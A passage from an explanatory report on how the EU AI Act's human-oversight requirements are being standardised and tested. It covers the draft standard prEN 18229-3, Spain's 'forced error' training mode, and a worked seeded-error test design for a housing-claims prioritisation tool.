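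A published standard triggers the presumption only once it has been cited. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law before submitting it for citation. So far only the quality-management standard, EN 18286, has completed this process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption concerns Article 17, so a provider that follows EN 18286 must show separately that its system meets Article 14.

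A finished standard on human oversight would still not cover the deployer's duties, which are in Article 26, because the presumption of conformity covers only the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The housing office could buy a tool that fully conforms to the standard and still give its official 60 files a day to check.

### Where the draft stands

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "pr" marks it as provisional. It is the third part of a framework whose other parts deal with logging and transparency. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the English text on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its page *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and it is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*.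 The same text would therefore have to suit both a dispatcher with seconds to react and an official with a pile of files.

The results of the consultation do not seem to have been published by early December 2026. EN 18286 took almost a year to go from consultation to citation. At that pace, the oversight standard would be ready in the summer of 2027, a few months before the rules for Annex III systems start to apply. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need an extension.

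In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), CEN and CENELEC announced an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the consultation result is positive. They then leave comments from the consultation for the next version. If the measure applies to the oversight draft, a clause that a hospital objected to in September could enter the standard unchanged.

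The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that anyone from a country with a CEN-CENELEC member may comment, even without belonging to a standards body. Few people seem to have done so through the British consultation page, BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It showed four comments in August 2026, although the consultation may still have been open and people could also comment by email.

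The price of the draft may be one obstacle, since DIN sells it from €105.20 and gives away only the table of contents. Once the Commission has adopted a harmonised standard, people can request it as an EU document, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that an overriding public interest justifies disclosure, but by then it is too late to influence the draft. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission in November 2026 for more openness about how these standards are developed. An Ombudsman inquiry document records that a complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

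### What the table of contents reveals

The headings that DIN publishes show which subjects the draft covers, but not what it requires. Several of these subjects do not appear in Article 14.

| Heading in the draft | Article 14 on the same subject |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Nothing on time |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Nothing specific |
| Overload and conflict | Nothing specific |
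| Testing for automation bias | Overseers must be able to remain aware of it |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | The same abilities, in points (d) and (e) |
| Manual reviewer independence mechanisms | Two people must verify a face match "separately" |

The draft sensibly places its clauses on reaction time and overload under risk management, since a provider that has to treat slow reactions and overloaded staff as risks must consider them while designing the system. The headings don't show whether the draft also sets a limit or only asks the provider to document something.

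The draft has separate headings for three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. None of them obviously describes an official who decides every case with the software's advice. In Baum and Laux's terms, all three seem to put a person on the loop. The draft's general clauses may cover decision-support tools. If they don't, a provider would have to fit these tools into categories better suited to systems that act by themselves. Face recognition is different, since one heading there is "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which sounds like withholding an identification until somebody has looked at it.

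The draft also covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including "limitations on residual risk". That heading matters for caseload pressure because a provider might otherwise leave the whole problem to its customers by telling them in the manual to allow enough time.

The clause on testing for automation bias fills less than a page, since it and the next clause both start on page 21. The rules for remote biometric identification take about three pages. A short clause can be strict, but that length leaves little room to specify how many errors a test should contain, how long people should have, or what result counts as a pass.

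The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/IEC DIS 42105* (2025) describes an international draft that gives all types of organisation guidance on human control and monitoring over the whole life of an AI system. The draft's twelve-week ballot opened in November 2025, and it was still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. It could help a housing office or hospital more directly than the European draft, since it is not mainly for providers, but it gives no presumption of conformity. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on international ones unless these are compatible with the Act's purpose.

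### Spain's "forced error" mode

While the standard is unfinished, national authorities are issuing their own advice. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to human oversight that came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which companies try out compliance under supervision. The guide's most practical idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that an organisation can see whether its staff notice.

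The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before the system goes live and later for training. It must run only in a test environment, with data and cases like the real ones, because a deliberate mistake in live use could lead to a real one. This goes well beyond a warning about automation bias. It also divides the work sensibly, since the provider can make the software fail on demand and the deployer has the people to test.

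AESIA illustrates forced error mode with two invented systems. One proposes amounts of financial aid for families. In this mode, it suggests an amount that does not match a family's income and needs, and the official has to spot this, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct amount. The other proposes insulin doses for patients with a pump. In this mode, it suggests an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to reject it and give the right one.

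The insulin example makes the doctor's task rather easy, because the system has identified the blood values as abnormal. Elsewhere in the guide, AESIA describes a harder failure, in which a faulty device measures the patient's blood wrongly and the system calculates a dose from that reading. A doctor who checked the dose against the system's own data would find nothing wrong. A test that included only errors with visible clues would therefore overstate how well the doctor protects patients. The test should also include errors that nobody could detect from the screen, because they show where a second measurement would do more good than a more attentive doctor.

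AESIA sets no time limit for the test, no number of errors and no pass mark. It also doesn't ask whether staff start rejecting correct outputs, which is a danger after an exercise that teaches them to look for mistakes. For high-risk systems, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even when there are many. This is hard to do well in practice. The Polish advisers validated every profile but almost never changed one.

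### Checklists and experiments

Some regulators will prefer to check documents. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways of testing for compliance and the problems with each. One is a checklist, with which an auditor would check whether the overseer has been trained and told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. This is quick and resembles how auditors already check software, but an organisation could tick every box while its overseers miss nearly every error. It is also unclear where the checklist should end, since it could specify the overseer's skills, the maximum length of a shift and much else.

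The alternative is an experiment in which people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. This tests what Article 14 is meant to achieve, but it takes money and people who know how to design and interpret such studies. The results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the study after every software update or change of staff.

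Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by calling for an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, so it would be better to base the choice on how the tool is used. If the tool advises on serious decisions and its users have little time, the provider should have to run an experiment with people, however good its paperwork is. A checklist may be enough where users have hours for each case and someone reviews their work.

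Their paper is a position paper with no data, but one of its warnings seems right whatever the method. Without concrete standards, a provider can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. The remedy is to require the provider to define success before the test.

They also want standards to keep up with research in psychology and human-computer interaction. The Commission's request is slightly at odds with this, because it requires standards to reflect the "state of the art" but defines this as accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include experimental research. Much of the work on countering automation bias is still experimental. Seeding errors and counting how many of them people catch is simpler and does not depend on any theory of why people miss them.

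### A test for the housing tool

Suppose the supplier of the housing tool wants to know whether officials catch the tool's mistakes at their normal pace. It takes 300 closed claims, a week's work at 60 a day. Two experienced officials each spend 20 minutes reading every file, without seeing the ranking, and agree under written criteria how urgent it was. The supplier then arranges the claims in five daily lists, with 270 where they belong and 30 urgent ones near the bottom. It picks the 30 from the kinds of claim its software gets wrong, such as those from self-employed applicants with irregular income.

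An official who has never seen these files now works through the lists in a copy of the real system, with 450 minutes a day and the usual screen. An error counts as caught if the official moves the claim up. Moving a claim that was in the right place counts as a wrong override. The results might look like this.

| | Claim in the wrong place (30) | Claim in the right place (270) |
|---|---|---|
| Official moves it | 12 caught | 27 wrongly overridden |
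| Official leaves it | 18 missed | 243 correctly accepted |

The official caught 12 of the 30 errors (40%) but also wrongly overrode 27 correct placements. As a result, 45 claims are now in the wrong place (18 + 27), compared with 30 if the official had left the list alone. The catch rate alone would not show this increase. The two mistakes are not equally serious, since a family facing eviction loses more from a delay than a routine applicant does. At these rates, the official's interventions are worthwhile if a missed error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrong override (27 ÷ 12).

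That figure depends on how often the tool is wrong. If it misplaces only 2% of claims in real use, it makes six errors a week. The same official would catch two or three of them and wrongly move about 29 other claims, so a missed error would have to be about 12 times as harmful as a wrong override. Avoiding wrong overrides therefore matters more as the tool becomes more accurate.

A second group of officials should do the same test with 20 minutes per file. If they catch 80% of the errors, time is the main problem, and the office needs more staff or fewer files. If they also catch 40%, more time will not help much, and the supplier should look at the screen, the training or the information in the file. A third group could work without any ranking, to show whether the tool leads people into mistakes they would not otherwise make. Some of the most useful findings from the experiments with doctors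 came from comparisons of this kind.

### What makes the test difficult

Testing one official on 30 errors gives only a rough estimate. If the official catches 12, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 58%. Testing five officials would narrow the range and show how much people differ, which matters because the officials in a given office may catch more or fewer errors than the average.

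People also behave differently when they expect mistakes. In the test, one claim in ten is in the wrong place, and an official who has found three errors by lunchtime will keep looking, but attention drifts at the real rate of one in fifty. The supplier could seed errors at the real rate, but including 30 of them would then take 1,500 files, or 25 working days for each official. Seeding 5% would take ten days and seems a reasonable compromise. It also helps to begin with a run of correct outputs, so that officials build some trust in the tool before it fails.

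With 300 files, preparing the right answers takes 200 hours and five officials need another 188 hours between them, or about 52 working days altogether. That is manageable for a supplier with many customers, which can reuse most of the files for the next version, but it would be far too much work for a single small office.

This test would also miss a gradual bias against a whole group, since no single file shows it. To cover that, the supplier could give a team leader four weeks of past rankings with such a bias built in, and see whether the team leader finds it in the time available for monitoring. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness often has no clear right answer to test people against. Building in the bias partly solves this problem, because the supplier knows what it changed, but the supplier can only build in the kinds of unfairness it has thought of.

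Tools used under time pressure need a different test set-up, because nobody can pause the event. For the cardiac-arrest software, trained actors could play the callers, since dispatchers cannot question a recording. The alert would appear about 80 seconds into the call, as it did in Copenhagen. Some alerts would be false, and some arrests would produce no alert. The service could then count how many dispatchers check the patient's breathing again after a correct alert, and how many recognise an arrest without an alert.

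### When the provider marks its own test

Most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own compliance. Under Article 43 of the Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces as amended, systems in every area of the annex except biometrics go through "internal control", in which the provider checks its quality management and technical documentation against the requirements without an outside body. Providers of remote face recognition may do the same only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's equivalent specifications. Until a standard on oversight exists, they will generally need an outside assessor. Medical devices already have an outside assessor under their own rules.

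The housing supplier would therefore choose the errors, the participants and the time limit, and then judge the result. It could get a flattering result without cheating. For example, it could test experienced officials with 20 minutes per file and accurately report that they catch 80% of errors, even if people in an office with 7.5 minutes per file catch only 40%. Nobody outside the company would normally see how it ran the test unless an authority asked for the documentation.

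There are decent reasons to let providers assess their own systems. They know better than anyone where their software fails, and outside assessors with experience of testing people rather than products are probably scarce. The standard could make self-assessment more trustworthy by settling the choices that a provider could otherwise make in its own favour. It could require participants who resemble the real users, the time limit that customers really work under, and a report of both missed errors and wrong overrides. The Commission gave JTC 21 the authority to do this by requesting verifiable criteria and assessment procedures that work when the provider does the assessing. The separate standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, was still under development in July 2026.

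The standard could also require providers to report the time limit they tested with alongside the result. The instructions for use would then include a review time, which few suppliers would specify voluntarily.

Buyers do not have to wait for the standard. A city can ask in its tender for the test results and a forced error mode like Spain's. It could then run a one-day test on 60 files with six seeded errors, at its own pace and with its own staff. Six errors are too few to measure a rate, but enough to reveal a large gap between the supplier's results and the city's. If the supplier's 80% detection rate held in that office, an official would catch two or fewer of the six less than 2% of the time.
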